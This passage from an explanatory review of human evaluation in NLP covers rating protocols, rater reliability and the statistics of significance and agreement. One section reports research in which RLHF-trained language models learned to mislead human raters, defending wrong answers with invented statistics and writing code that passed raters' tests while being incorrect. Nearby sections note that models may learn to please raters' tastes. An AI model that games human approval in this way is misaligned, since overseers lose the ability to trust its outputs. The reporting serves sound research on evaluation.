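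Raters can also work on several translations at once. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators judge ten sets of English-to-Japanese translations, one of them human, showing them one to four translations at a time. The raters still marked errors and gave each translation its own score, so the results remained absolute.

When raters saw three translations at once instead of one, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20 to 17 points. Raters were no more consistent, however, when they scored a duplicate of a translation they had already judged. The layout also affected the ranking, moving the human translation from fifth to third. A translation scored slightly lower when it appeared beside a strong one, so researchers need to vary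 which systems appear together.

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional raters existing MQM marks and asked them to delete, change or add marks. The marks came from the same rater, another rater or an automatic system, and the raters did not know which. The translations were news texts from WMT 2023, translated from Chinese to English and English to German.

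Raters kept more than 80% of their own earlier marks unchanged, but they added new marks equal to 30% to 41% of the earlier number, so even professionals had evidently missed many errors on the first pass. They kept 62% to 67% of another person's marks. When reviewing the automatic system's marks, they kept only about 48% and added 1.7 to 2 times as many errors as the system had found.

A second pass could make raters too trusting, so Riley and colleagues planted false errors in one document per language pair. Raters left 13% of the false errors unchanged in Chinese to English and 25% in English to German. A few raters accounted for much of this, including one German rater who accepted 79%.

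Second passes brought raters closer together. For English to German, two first-pass raters agreed on which of two translations was better, or that they were equal, about 57% of the time, compared with about 65% when both sets of marks had been through a second pass. Different people produced the two sets, so they had not copied from each other. Agreement is still only indirect evidence of accuracy, and a second human pass takes extra time. Starting from automatic marks avoids that extra time, and it took 2% to 12% less time than starting from nothing. It also brought raters closer to the twice-checked human marks in nearly every comparison.

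### Fact lists and raters' prior preferences

Liu and colleagues built RoSE, the largest test of fact lists. It contains about 22,000 annotations of summaries from 28 systems, covering news articles and conversations. The researchers spent around 150 hours writing the facts, and crowd workers then looked for them in the summaries.

Workers answering yes-or-no questions about single facts had an agreement of about 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Agreement was only 0.22 to 0.35 when workers from the same pool rated summaries from 1 to 5. The yes-or-no questions leave less room for opinion, as the protocol intends, but workers can still agree on a wrong answer.

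Longer summaries tend to contain more facts, so Liu and colleagues also calculated an adjusted score:

adjusted score = share of facts found × e^(min(0, (1 − s/r)/α))

Here s is the length of the summary, r is the length of the reference, and α controls the strength of the penalty. With α = 2, the value they used for one news collection, a summary twice as long as the reference keeps 61% of its score.

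They then compared protocols on summaries of 100 news articles by 12 systems. Some workers rated the summaries without seeing the article, which revealed their prior preferences, meaning what they liked regardless of the article's content. Others rated how well each summary captured the article. The systems' average scores under these two protocols correlated at 0.93, and both rose with summary length.

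Part of this correlation could arise because a good summary may look good even to someone who has not read the article. A smaller check makes that explanation less convincing and suggests that personal taste also mattered. Among four workers who had each judged about 20 articles, a worker's ratings with the article correlated at 0.40 with their own ratings without it, but at only 0.19 with other workers' ratings of the same summaries with the article.

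In a further comparison of four systems, GPT-3 got the highest ratings whether or not raters saw the article, but the lowest scores for matching the reference. Liu and colleagues warn that language models trained on human feedback may learn to suit raters' general tastes instead of doing the task well. This would be an example of Goodhart's law applying to human ratings as well as to metrics.

Scoring with a fact list has its own bias, because it assumes that the reference is the ideal summary. Workers who saw the article rated the references below the summaries of all four systems. GPT-3's football summary mentioned that pundits thought the collision deserved a penalty, but it got no credit for this because the fact wasn't on the list. A false statement wouldn't have lowered the score either, unless it made the summary too long. The fact list is the better test of whether a system reproduces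 chosen content, but it can't show which summary would be most useful to a reader.

### Choices common to all protocols

Every protocol must define the quality that raters judge. In the leaflet example, "Which reads better?" and "Which is more faithful?" would produce opposite winners. A pilot can show whether raters understand the definition and whether the categories cover what they find. Freitag and colleagues added the category for hopelessly garbled segments after their pilot. ESA raters must complete a short tutorial correctly before they begin.

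Raters also need to see enough of the text. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) argue that raters who see isolated sentences cannot detect errors that only the surrounding text reveals. The German pronoun "sie", for instance, can mean "she", "it" or "they", and a single sentence may not show which is right. Whole documents are more tiring to rate, though, and raters in the ESA experiment complained mainly about their length.

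The order in which raters see the systems' output matters because raters change as they work. In the same experiment, they became about 0.2 seconds faster with each segment, so a system that always appeared last would be judged more quickly. Freitag and colleagues gave each rater the documents and systems in a different random order. They also hid the systems' names, since raters may judge a text differently if they know it came from a machine or a particular company.

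Researchers can check whether raters are paying attention by including items whose correct ratings are already known. GENIE mixed in human-written answers, which raters should accept, and answers to other questions, which they should reject. In an evaluation of German-to-English translation, GENIE used such items to find and remove 5 of 88 crowd workers.

### What each protocol suits

The best protocol depends on the decision that researchers need to make. All of those in the table are forms of intrinsic evaluation.

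| Protocol | Suits | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale or direct assessment | Quick overall scores for many outputs | Which faults lowered a score |
| Pairwise comparison | Choosing between two systems, especially for open-ended text | How good either system is |
| MQM | Finding out what kinds of error a system makes | Overall quality beyond the marked errors, on a scale that allows for text length |
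| ESA | Ranking translation systems when MQM experts are scarce or too expensive | The kinds of error, or a complete record of where they are |
| Fact list | Checking whether a summary covers agreed content | Whether that content was the right choice, or whether anything else in the summary is true |

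## Experiments on raters: who judges, and what sways them

Freitag and colleagues had crowd workers and professional translators score the same translations on the same scale, and the two groups ranked them differently. The crowd workers may have been less skilled, been less careful, or wanted something else from a translation. Other researchers have looked into such explanations by giving one task to different kinds of people. They have also tested whether a text's style can lead raters to miss its faults.

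### Telling machine text from human text

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested how well untrained people could tell machine-written text from human-written text. They recruited 780 raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each rater read five stories, local news articles or recipes, each a little over 100 words long, and rated them on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". The machine-written passages came from OpenAI's GPT-2 or its successor, GPT-3.

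Raters correctly identified whether a person or a model wrote a passage 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3. Guessing would give 50%. Raters were about equally confident in both cases. In the GPT-3 experiments, they judged nearly two thirds of the passages to be human-written.

Clark and colleagues then gave 1,170 new raters one of three kinds of brief training before they judged the GPT-3 passages. The figures below are averages over the three kinds of text.

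| Training | Correct answers | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Written advice on what to look for | 52% | 49% |
| Three practice passages, with the answers explained | 55% | 65% |
| Three pairs of human and machine passages, with the answers explained | 53% | 53% |

Only the practice passages made a statistically significant difference overall, and their effect was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. They also raised raters' confidence far more than their accuracy.

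GPT-3 is long out of date, and a rater who cannot identify a text's source may still judge its quality well. The reasons raters gave are more worrying for human evaluation. In a sample of 150 explanations from untrained raters, comments on form, such as spelling and style, were nearly twice as common as comments on content. Raters also cited the same features, including spelling mistakes, as evidence for opposite conclusions. After the practice passages, the share of comments about content doubled to 50%, so the training at least changed what raters paid attention to.

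Some people are much better than others at recognizing machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge articles from American newspapers and magazines, mixed with machine-written articles on the same topics. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 57% of the machine articles but also flagged about half of the human ones, while rating their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five often used language models for writing. They received no training or feedback, yet their majority vote was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles, even though some of the machine articles had been rewritten to disguise them.

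The inexperienced raters took any unusual word as a sign that a machine wrote the text, while the experienced ones looked for words they knew the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial".

The group had only five people, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of a rater who had already done very well. One of the five later caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, then a new reasoning model, and none of those rewritten to sound more human. This failure didn't show in the majority vote because the other four still caught most of them. All the models date from 2024, so the raters' skill may not carry over to current ones. Spotting a model's habits is also a different skill from judging whether an article is accurate or useful.

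### Crowd workers and teachers

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) asked for ratings of quality instead. They took 200 writing prompts, each with one short story by a person and one by a version of GPT-2 trained on such stories. Crowd workers and three English teachers scored the stories from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability.

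| Raters | Coherence, human stories | Coherence, GPT-2 stories | Relevance, human stories | Relevance, GPT-2 stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who saw one kind of story | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd workers who saw both side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The ranges in the first row come from repeating the experiment on three days with new workers. On the third day, the human stories scored 3.46 for relevance, almost the same as GPT-2's 3.44, although GPT-2's stories often strayed from the prompt within a few sentences.

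Many of the crowd workers had evidently not read the stories. Mechanical Turk recorded an average of 360 seconds per story for one worker, but the median gap between that worker's submissions was 13 seconds. The fastest teacher took about four times that long. When Karpinska and colleagues removed workers whose median time was under 40 seconds, they lost 42% of the ratings on average. Admitting only workers with a good record on the platform did not solve the problem, partly because people who post tasks there rarely reject bad work.

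The comparison is somewhat unfair to the crowd workers, because each teacher rated both sets of stories, a week apart, while the workers in the first row saw only one kind. Workers who saw both kinds together rated the human stories 0.79 points higher on relevance. The gap was 1.28 points for the teachers and at most 0.27 for workers who saw only one kind. A good part of the teachers' advantage therefore comes from having something to compare a story with. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, whereas most crowd workers rated only one or two.

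The teachers cost little more. Three ratings for each of 200 stories came to $144 with crowd workers and $187.50 with teachers.

### Screening for agreement

Researchers can try to screen out careless crowd workers in advance. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022; published at ACL 2023) did this for summary evaluation, starting with 200 Mechanical Turk workers who had each completed more than 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 99%. The workers answered yes-or-no questions about three summaries, such as whether everything in the summary was also in the article. One item told them to ignore the question and pick a particular answer, and 62 failed to do it. Only 26 did well enough to take a second test, which involved scoring 40 summaries and took about an hour, and 12 finished it. Finding these workers cost about $43 each.

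Zhang and colleagues then asked workers how much content a summary shared with a reference. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53 among the eight screened workers who completed the task and 0.08 among 276 unscreened workers.

But the screened workers may have agreed on wrong answers. On a sample of 50 questions, their scores correlated with experts' scores at only 0.03. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be fairly strong in either direction. The language model GPT-4 reached 0.83 on the same questions, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.96. Clark and colleagues had also found that higher agreement between raters was not associated with higher accuracy.

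Weak screening of crowd workers is still expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people and language models at deciding whether "they" is singular or plural in a sentence. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowd workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable answers from about $41 to $93. The same number from local students cost $69. The students were right 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the crowd workers who called themselves experts in English, though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

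### Trained writers and general readers

In creative writing, careful raters may still prefer different texts. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had language models and 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitate famous authors in passages of up to 450 words. In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and sample passages as the writers. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's complete works.

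The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between a human passage and a machine passage without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. The table shows how often each group chose the machine passage. The percentages for the fine-tuned models come directly from the paper, and those for the prompted models are calculated from its odds ratios.

| Passages and question | Trained writers | General readers |
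|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, better writing | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted models, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned models, better writing | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned models, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

General readers judged the prompted models to be better than people, but writers judged them to be clearly worse, so a developer's conclusion would have depended on which group they asked. The writers' training may have inclined them towards the human passages, since members of the same group had written them. But they preferred the fine-tuned machine passages to the human ones, so they were not simply favouring their colleagues' style.

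### Confident wording

Some properties of a text affect ratings without making the text better. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether assertiveness is one of them. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions about tone. Crowd workers then marked the errors in each output. The researchers carefully checked 300 outputs themselves to estimate the real error rates. The table excludes outputs in which the model refused the request.

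| Tone requested | Outputs in which crowd workers found a factual error | Outputs in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. They reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious outputs, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones.

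The researchers' percentages are based on about 60 outputs for each tone, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be partly chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings may be biased. Even so, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide to be explained by small samples. Workers had instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for checking two outputs for seven kinds of error, which gave them little reason to look up much.

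First impressions may also have influenced the raters. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues included outputs that answered a different request. Workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither quality depends on the request. The researchers suspect that people decide early whether a response is good, and that this opinion affects their answers to specific questions. If so, asking about errors one by one does not fully prevent general impressions from affecting an evaluation.

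Overall scores were even less sensitive to factual errors. When a separate group of workers rated the outputs from 1 to 5 by their own criteria, refusing a request lowered the score most, and factual errors much less. In the experiment on tone, assertiveness and overall quality scores correlated at 0.68. This doesn't prove that tone raised the scores, because good answers may sound more confident.

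### Outputs trained to win approval

Persuasive wording is a more serious problem when developers train models on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after this training.

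Wen and colleagues gave people two timed tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. The researchers had a key to the right answers that people had prepared without time limits.

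| Task and source of the training signal | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed, so the true gain in the earlier equation was close to zero and nearly all of the measured gain was bias, even though people had made the measurements.

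The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing invented evidence. One answer cited made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and a rater accepted it because of them. The programs became harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test the raters wrote. Raters did not put less effort into judging the trained models' output. Those judging answers used their full three minutes both before and after the models were trained, and those judging programs spent slightly longer after. Most raters made more mistakes after the models were trained, including 90% of those judging programs.

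Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate and misled people far less when they were wrong. The problem therefore seems to be rewarding approval, not the training method itself.

The experiment used small models, with about 7 billion parameters, and gave raters three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, which is too little time to read them properly. With more time, raters might have caught many of the errors. For programs, Wen and colleagues based the training signal on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, not on human judgments. They chose this stand-in because students in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests of their own. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's.

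### Raters who use language models themselves

A rater can also paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers that they believed came from a language model. The share was 60% among those with more than five years of experience. These figures count researchers who noticed the problem, so they are weak evidence of how many workers do it. Velutharambath and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers rely on language models to produce text, and another study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions.

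The researchers mostly relied on weak signs that workers had used AI, such as a typical chatbot style or an unusually fast answer. Common precautions included warnings and attention checks, but a language model can pass ordinary quality checks, and a warning may give workers the idea of using one. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

The survey covered written answers, so its percentages can't be taken as rates for scores or pairwise choices. Clicking on a number is so easy that a chatbot may not save any time, unless the rater would otherwise have to read a long text. But a score has no writing style that could reveal the use of a chatbot. The problem also bears directly on evaluation, since 58% of the researchers with experience of such studies had used them to evaluate model output.

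If several raters consult the same chatbot, their scores will probably agree more closely, and researchers may mistake this agreement for a sign of quality. They would in effect be paying for an LLM's judgments and reporting them as a human evaluation. Clark and colleagues recommend asking raters for written reasons, which researchers can inspect, but raters could use a chatbot to write those too.

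### Error or difference of view

Researchers often treat disagreement between raters as error, which they try to reduce by screening people or averaging their scores. Good evidence supports this view. Unscreened workers in the study by Zhang and colleagues barely agreed, and screening helped a great deal. Even experts make mistakes. Karpinska and colleagues had two of the teachers redo 60 ratings on which they had differed most, without seeing their earlier answers. In about 20% of cases, a teacher contradicted their own first rating because of a lapse. After discussion, the two agreed on 80% of the stories.

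The opposing view is that disagreement can reveal something about the text or its readers. The teachers still disagreed after discussion because they differed in strictness. One had also marked down slang that broke the rules of grammar but suited the story, while the other had not, so an average of their scores would represent neither opinion.

Ambiguous texts and raters' mistakes can both cause disagreement in the same data. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports an experiment in which 165 American crowd workers sorted texts into categories, using tasks from 14 earlier studies. The workers disagreed more on texts that were also ambiguous to other people or language models, so some of their disagreement came from the texts. But they agreed with human coders less than language models did, on both reliable and unreliable tasks, which suggests that they also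 made more mistakes.

A group can have a real preference even when its members agree little. In comparisons involving prompted models, the general readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues had an agreement of only 0.08 on which passage was better written, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. Yet the general readers chose the machine passage 57% of the time, and the sample was large enough to rule out luck. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low agreement to diverse tastes, but it could also arise if enough readers carelessly picked at random. Asking the same people again would help to separate the two explanations, because choices based on taste should be more consistent than random ones.

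Disagreement among raters is easiest to treat as error when the question has a correct answer, such as whether a summary contradicts its source. Averaging their ratings is harder to defend for questions of taste, where reporting each group of readers separately may be more informative.

### When expert raters are needed

Ordinary readers may also become worse at judging a text as the text improves. Reiter argues this in *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?*, citing an ACL 2023 study led by Zixiu Wu and Simone Balloccu. Therapists and lay people judged whether short replies were appropriate. The replies restated what a client had said, as a therapist might, such as "It sounds like you're really upset with her because she invaded your privacy." The two groups' judgements correlated at 0.74 for GPT-2's replies but only 0.44 for GPT-3's. Reiter suggests that the faults in better text are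 subtler, or that its fluency misleads people without training.

The drop could also have a statistical cause. If most of GPT-3's replies were acceptable, they varied less in quality, which would lower the correlation even if lay people judged as well as before. But the finding fits other evidence that the errors remaining in fluent, confident text tend to take knowledge or effort to find. Gehrmann and colleagues likewise report that researchers came to need English teachers or trained raters to tell newer machine text from human writing.

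The study of therapists also found that replies written by real therapists scored lower when raters saw them among GPT-3's replies than among GPT-2's. This happened with both groups of raters, but the effect was much stronger among lay people, one of whom judged the same human reply coherent in one experiment and incoherent in the other. A system can therefore appear to catch up with people partly because raters give human replies lower scores when they see them alongside the system's.

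Experts are not always worth the extra trouble. Reiter recalls a 2009 evaluation of weather forecasts in which experts and lay people gave similar results. Expertise also does not guarantee good judgement. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, warns that groups of experts may disagree with each other. In the study by Wen and colleagues, experienced programmers still approved many faulty programs. Expert raters also need enough time to check an output and need to know what mistakes it is likely to contain.

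The case for expert raters is strongest when a text may contain errors that its intended readers could not detect, especially if developers have trained the system on such readers' approval. It is weakest when the question is what those readers enjoy or understand. An evaluation of a patient leaflet may need both groups, with pharmacists checking the dose and patients showing whether they can follow the instructions.

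## How many judgements are enough: the statistics of human evaluation

After choosing a protocol and suitable raters, researchers still have to decide how many judgements to collect. Suppose they report that raters preferred a new system's output to the old system's 55% of the time. If raters had to pick a winner, the new system won 55 of every 100 comparisons. If raters could also declare a tie and the researchers left the ties out, the same figure could come from 33 wins, 27 losses and 40 ties. The percentage also doesn't show how much better the winning texts were, or whether some raters always favour the new system while others never do.

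### Reading a 55% preference

Two equally good systems would each win half of the comparisons in the long run, but a sample rarely splits exactly in half. For n independent judgements, the standard error of a preference rate p is √(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose raters prefer a new system in 55% of 170 judgements, which is about the median number of rated samples in published papers. The standard error is 3.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 47.5% to 62.5%, so the new system could be clearly better or slightly worse.

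Researchers usually call a preference statistically significant if two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven less than 5% of the time. Statistical power is the probability that a study gets a significant result when a difference of a given size really exists. Many researchers aim for 80%. The number of judgements this takes is roughly

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

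where p is the true preference, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. For p = 0.55, n is about 780.

| True preference for the new system | Judgements needed for 80% power | Power with 170 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 8% |
| 55% | 780 | 26% |
| 60% | 190 | 75% |
| 65% | 85 | 98% |

A study with 170 judgements therefore has about one chance in four of detecting a true preference of 55%, so a non-significant result is poor evidence that the systems are equally good.

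A significant result from such a study is also misleading. With 170 judgements, a preference must reach about 57.5% to be significant, so if the true figure is 55%, every significant result in the new system's favour exaggerates it. Those results would average about 60%, which doubles the system's lead over an even split from 5 percentage points to about 10. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warn in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that this exaggeration can distort a whole literature if researchers publish mainly significant findings.

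Card and colleagues also looked at 41 papers from EMNLP 2019, a leading NLP conference, that compared systems on rating scales. Raters judged 100 items or fewer in 69% of the experiments and more than 200 in only 18%. The number of ratings per item was not reported for 34% of the experiments. Smaller studies reported slightly larger gains, as one would expect if unimpressive results went unpublished, but the pattern was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

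Tests that are scored automatically can also have too few items to detect small gains reliably. On MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, papers that claimed a new record reported an average gain of 0.63 percentage points. Card and colleagues estimated that the test's 1,725 items could reliably detect only gains of about 1.6 points or more.

### Judgements that are not independent

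The figure of 780 assumes that each judgement is independent of the others. Three raters who compare the same two summaries provide less information than three raters who compare different pairs, because a summary that happened to turn out well will probably win all three votes. A standard correction is

effective number = total number / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judgements per item and ρ is the correlation between two judgements of the same item. Suppose three raters judge each of 260 items, and ρ is 0.5. Their 780 judgements are worth 390 independent ones, and the power to detect a 55% preference falls from 80% to about 50%.

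The same correction applies when one rater makes many judgements. Some raters may like long texts, for instance, and favour whichever system writes them. If ten raters make 78 judgements each and the correlation ρ between a rater's own judgements is only 0.05, the 780 judgements are as informative as about 160 independent ones. The researchers need more raters, because giving the same ten more texts would barely help when each can contribute the equivalent of at most 1/ρ, or 20, independent judgements.

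Rating two systems on the same inputs makes the comparison between them more precise. An unusually hard input lowers both scores, so its effect largely cancels when researchers subtract one from the other. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) measured this benefit in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, using six sets of human ratings from WMT. Rating the two systems on different inputs would have increased the variance of the estimated difference by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. At the upper end, researchers would need 2.8 times as many ratings for the same precision.

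Bootstrap resampling can account for the grouping of ratings by item and by rater. Suppose 20 raters have each scored two systems on the same 100 items. The researchers draw 100 items at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and draw 20 raters in the same way. They then recalculate the difference between the systems from the ratings those raters gave those items. They repeat this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences forms an approximate 95% confidence interval. If they resampled only the items, the interval would not reflect how much the result might change with different raters.

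A mixed-effects model handles the same problem with an equation:

rating = baseline + system + rater + item + (rater × system) + (item × system) + noise

The rater term accounts for how strict each rater is, and the rater × system term accounts for a rater's particular liking for one system. The two item terms do the same for texts. Researchers estimate how much each term varies and use these estimates to calculate the uncertainty in the difference between systems. Neither method works well with only three raters, because three are too few to estimate how much raters in general differ.

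Card and colleagues fitted such models to several large datasets and used the estimates to simulate studies of different sizes. They assumed a true difference between two systems, generated many artificial studies, and counted how many gave a significant result in the right direction. With the level of variation found in most of the datasets, the most common design at EMNLP 2019, three raters and 100 items, lacked adequate power unless the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5, a very large gap between two competing systems. Even with less variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 on 100 items required at least ten ratings per item.

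*Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (Wein, Homan and colleagues, 2023), an ACL 2023 theme paper, examined what researchers lose when they ignore variation among responses to the same item. Wein and colleagues simulated a test with 1,000 items, each with five numerical responses from people and five from each of two systems. The better system was the one whose responses were closer to the people's. Because they had designed the data, they could calculate the true p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large if the systems were equally good, and compare it with the p-value a researcher would estimate from a single test set.

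Resampling the items and keeping all five responses gave an estimate within 0.007 of the true p-value at every level of difference between the systems. With only the first response to each item, the error reached 0.063, more than the usual significance threshold of 0.05. A second simulation, modelled on real ratings of toxic comments, gave a similar contrast. These errors are for the best scoring formula for each method, picked from nine formulas for the five-response method but only six for the other, which makes the contrast look somewhat larger than it is.

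### Measuring agreement

Many papers report how much their raters agreed. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. If two raters decide whether each of 100 summaries is accurate, their percent agreement is the number of summaries they labelled the same way.

| | Rater B: accurate | Rater B: inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: accurate** | 85 | 5 |
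| **Rater A: inaccurate** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 of the 100, which looks impressive. But both call 90% of the summaries accurate, so they would often agree even if they labelled at random in those proportions. Both would choose "accurate" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "inaccurate" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, for an expected agreement of 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters achieved:

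κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The low kappa reflects real disagreement, since the raters agreed on only 5 of the 15 summaries that either of them called inaccurate. If each had called half of the summaries accurate and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.80. This makes it hard to compare kappas from datasets with different proportions of good and bad texts.

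Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average difference between any two ratings in the whole dataset. For labels, the difference is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't, which gives an alpha of 0.45 for the table above. For numerical scales, researchers usually square the difference, so a difference of four points counts 16 times as much as a difference of one.

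High agreement doesn't prove that ratings are valid. If both raters assume that a confident summary must be accurate, they will miss the same errors and still get a high kappa.

### Stable rankings from raters who disagree

Raters who often disagree about individual texts can still rank systems reliably. Suppose two raters' scores for the same text typically differ by 20 points, purely at random. Over 400 texts, their average scores will typically differ by only 20/√400, or 1 point.

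Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, using nearly 140,000 MQM ratings of translated segments. Three professional translators rated every system's translation of each document. The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly two raters ranked the systems. Tau is the share of system pairs that both raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

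| Basis for ranking the systems | English to German | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| One document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| All documents that both raters judged | 0.69 | 0.85 |

For English to Chinese, two raters put about 65% of pairs of systems in the same order on a typical document, but more than 90% over all the documents they shared. They agreed less than the raters for German did on single documents, but more on the overall ranking. Agreement on individual texts is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a ranking is.

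Averaging over more texts removes only the random part of the disagreement between raters. If one rater consistently prefers literal translations and another prefers free ones, they may rank translation systems differently no matter how many texts they read.

Riley and colleagues also tested which study designs give the same ranking when repeated. They drew many small simulated studies from their ratings and compared them in pairs. A pair of studies counted as stable if every significant difference in the first went in the same direction in the second, whether or not it was significant there. The share of stable pairs is the Stable Ranking Probability. One reversed difference makes a pair unstable, so the measure depends mainly on systems of similar quality. They also tried averages of Kendall's tau, but pairs of systems that were easy to tell apart dominated the results. *STABLEVAL* (2026)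 uses a form of Kendall's tau to check how much a ranking changes when only some of the raters take part.

Their clearest recommendation is to give one rater every system's translation of the same document. Otherwise a lenient rater might judge more of one system's output and raise its score. They also recommend giving all raters an equal share of the work. Researchers can adjust for differences in strictness afterwards by subtracting a rater's mean from each of their scores and dividing by the standard deviation. This helped most in studies that had not followed the other advice.

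Stability is a limited standard. A study too small to find any significant difference would count as perfectly stable, because it has no finding that a repeat could reverse. Raters who always preferred the longest translation would also produce a very stable ranking.

### One rating per item or several

Riley and colleagues recommend a single rating for each item, so that a fixed budget covers as many items as possible. Khashabi and colleagues' experiment on answers to questions, described earlier, pointed the same way. The reason is visible in the variance of an average difference between two systems:

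variance = (k × σ_item² + σ_rating²) / B

Here B is the total number of ratings of the difference, k is the number per item, σ_item is how much the true difference varies between items, and σ_rating is the random variation between ratings of one item. For a fixed B, increasing k can only raise the variance. With σ_item = 15, σ_rating = 20 and 300 ratings, the standard error is 1.4 points for 300 items rated once and 1.9 points for 100 items rated three times.

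The formula treats every rating as equally expensive. Collecting several ratings per item may be more efficient if new items are scarce or take a long time to prepare. Researchers also need more than one rating for some items to measure agreement.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reach the opposite conclusion. In their simulations, based on datasets such as ratings of offensive tweets, even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures. With a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item on fewer items could give more reproducible results.

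The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different tasks. Riley and colleagues average people's ratings of each system, whereas Homan and colleagues test how closely a model's answers match people's answers to each item. Suppose half of all readers find a tweet offensive (1) and half do not (0). A model that predicts 0.5 is right about the average, and a model that predicts 1 is off by 0.5. But if the dataset has only one reader's answer per tweet, the first model always appears to be off by 0.5, and the second appears to be off by 0 half of the time and by 1 the other half, which also averages 0.5. Even with a million such tweets, the two models would have about the same average error, and only more readers per tweet could show which is better.

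### Correcting a metric with a few human ratings

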